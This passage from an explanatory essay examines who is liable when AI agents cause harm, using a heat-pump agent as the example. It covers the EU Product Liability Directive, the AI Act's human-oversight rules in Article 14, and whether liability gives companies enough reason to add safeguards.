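A family in the EU whose pipes burst has a stronger claim than the shop, because the error damaged property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Companies can't use their terms to exclude this liability, so a clause like "solely responsible" wouldn't protect them from the family's claim.

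The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. If the heat pump stays off and a pipe floods the living room, the family can claim for the floor. If a frail grandmother becomes seriously ill from the cold, she can claim too. But if nothing breaks and the family spends £150 on a hotel because the house is cold, they can't claim that money under the directive. They also can't claim for higher bills if the agent chooses expensive hours all winter.

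It is less obvious which company is liable. Several may have contributed to the failure:

- The heat pump's maker sold a device that obeyed a command to stay off below freezing. A court might find the device unsafe for lacking frost protection that no outside command could switch off.
- The app's developer sold the agent that sent the command. It counts as a manufacturer because software is a product.
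- The aggregator may have switched the heat pump off to help the grid and failed to switch it back on. The directive covers a digital service only if the product needs it for one of its functions. Remote temperature control can qualify, but general advice on energy use wouldn't.
- The model provider supplied the language model inside the agent. To hold it liable, the family would have to show that the model itself was defective.

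The claim against the model provider is the weakest of these. A general-purpose model that produces one bad heating plan in a hundred may work as well as anyone expected. The developer chose to connect it to a heat pump without a check that blocks any plan it can't confirm is safe. The developer was in the best position to add that check, which is a good reason to hold it responsible.

The heat pump's maker can also be liable for the agent if it supplied the agent or agreed to its integration. The maker's liability is doubtful if the owner connected an app the maker had never heard of. The maker of a popular heat pump therefore has a reason to limit which agents can control it, which would make homes safer but could also shut out competitors.

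If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, but the family still has to show that a defect is likely. A log of each command, with its sender and time, would help a great deal.

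Many families will never use these rules, because their home insurance pays for burst pipes. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and has more reason to do so than any single family because it may have a thousand similar claims from the same cold night.

The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products. That Act predates apps, and whether it treats software by itself as a product is uncertain. A British family might have to prove negligence or rely on its contract with the aggregator. Older EU products are in a similar position. A heat pump sold in 2025, for example, remains under the previous directive, from 1985.

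### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Product liability applies only after someone suffers harm. The EU's AI Act requires precautions beforehand, but the strictest apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, except when detecting fraud, and serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

Few of the agents described so far fall into these groups. A lender's agent that decides whether to offer someone a £5,000 loan is high-risk, but the borrower's own agent that applies for it probably isn't. Ordinary payments and stock orders aren't on the list. An agent that schedules one home's heat pump is unlikely to count either, because a safety component protects the supply or the people around it. The Act's introduction gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of such a component. An aggregator's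 software might qualify if its purpose is to prevent overloads, but that is less clear if it mainly sells spare capacity.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
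4. disregard, override or reverse the output;
5. stop the system safely.

The oversight rule doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so an observer with good information and a working stop control could satisfy it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy, and the article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

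These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Data protection law already entitles people in the EU to human intervention in many significant decisions that a machine makes alone, which can include a refusal of credit.

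### Would liability alone be enough?

If companies paid for every loss their agents caused, regulators might not need to decide how much autonomy an agent should have. A company would add an approval request or an enforced limit whenever it prevented more loss than it cost. But companies usually pay for only some of the losses, so the calculation for them is different. A safeguard is profitable if

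share of losses the company pays × losses prevented > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a check on payees costs a company £1 per customer a year and prevents £4 of customers' losses. The check is clearly worth having, but if only one in ten customers who lose money gets compensation, it saves the company just 40p. The company has no financial reason to add the check unless it expects to pay more than a quarter of the losses.

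Small losses are the most common reason that share is low. An agent that hires the first plumber to reply, as in the earlier example, costs its owner £40. If it does this to a million customers, they lose £40 million in total. Hardly any will find out, and those who do won't go to court over £40. Moffatt pursued Air Canada over about C$650, but most people would have given up.

Fear of losing customers might keep companies careful where lawsuits don't. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. But they can't leave over mistakes they never notice. A regulator can do more than a court about such mistakes, because it can test an agent on thousands of purchases and add up the overcharging. Britain's competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Mills adds that making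 senior managers personally accountable could stop firms from treating fines as a business cost.

Liability also works badly when strangers bear the loss. The shop's mistaken order may lead the wholesaler to order more and a factory to hire extra staff. If the factory then has to let them go, it would struggle to recover its loss from the shop, because the two have no contract and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses of this kind. And no one could show which of ten thousand dishwashers overloaded a local cable. A rule that applies to every device, like the random delay in British car chargers, prevents the harm without anyone having to prove who caused it.

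A developer with £50,000 in the bank can't repay 1,000 households that each lost £20,000, even if a court orders it to. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer might require enforced limits on the agent before covering it. Without insurance, households' main protection is the cap on what each agent can access.

Liability rules can encourage companies to seek human approval too often. If a customer bears the loss from any action she approves, the company gains by asking her to approve everything, although people who review many requests catch few errors. Making banks refund every mistaken agent payment would remove that incentive, but banks might then refuse to deal with agents at all, and some customers would stop checking what their agents did.

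A narrower rule could make the company that designed the request bear the loss unless it had tested customers with planted errors and found that most of them caught that kind of mistake. Companies that send fifty requests a day would struggle to show this.
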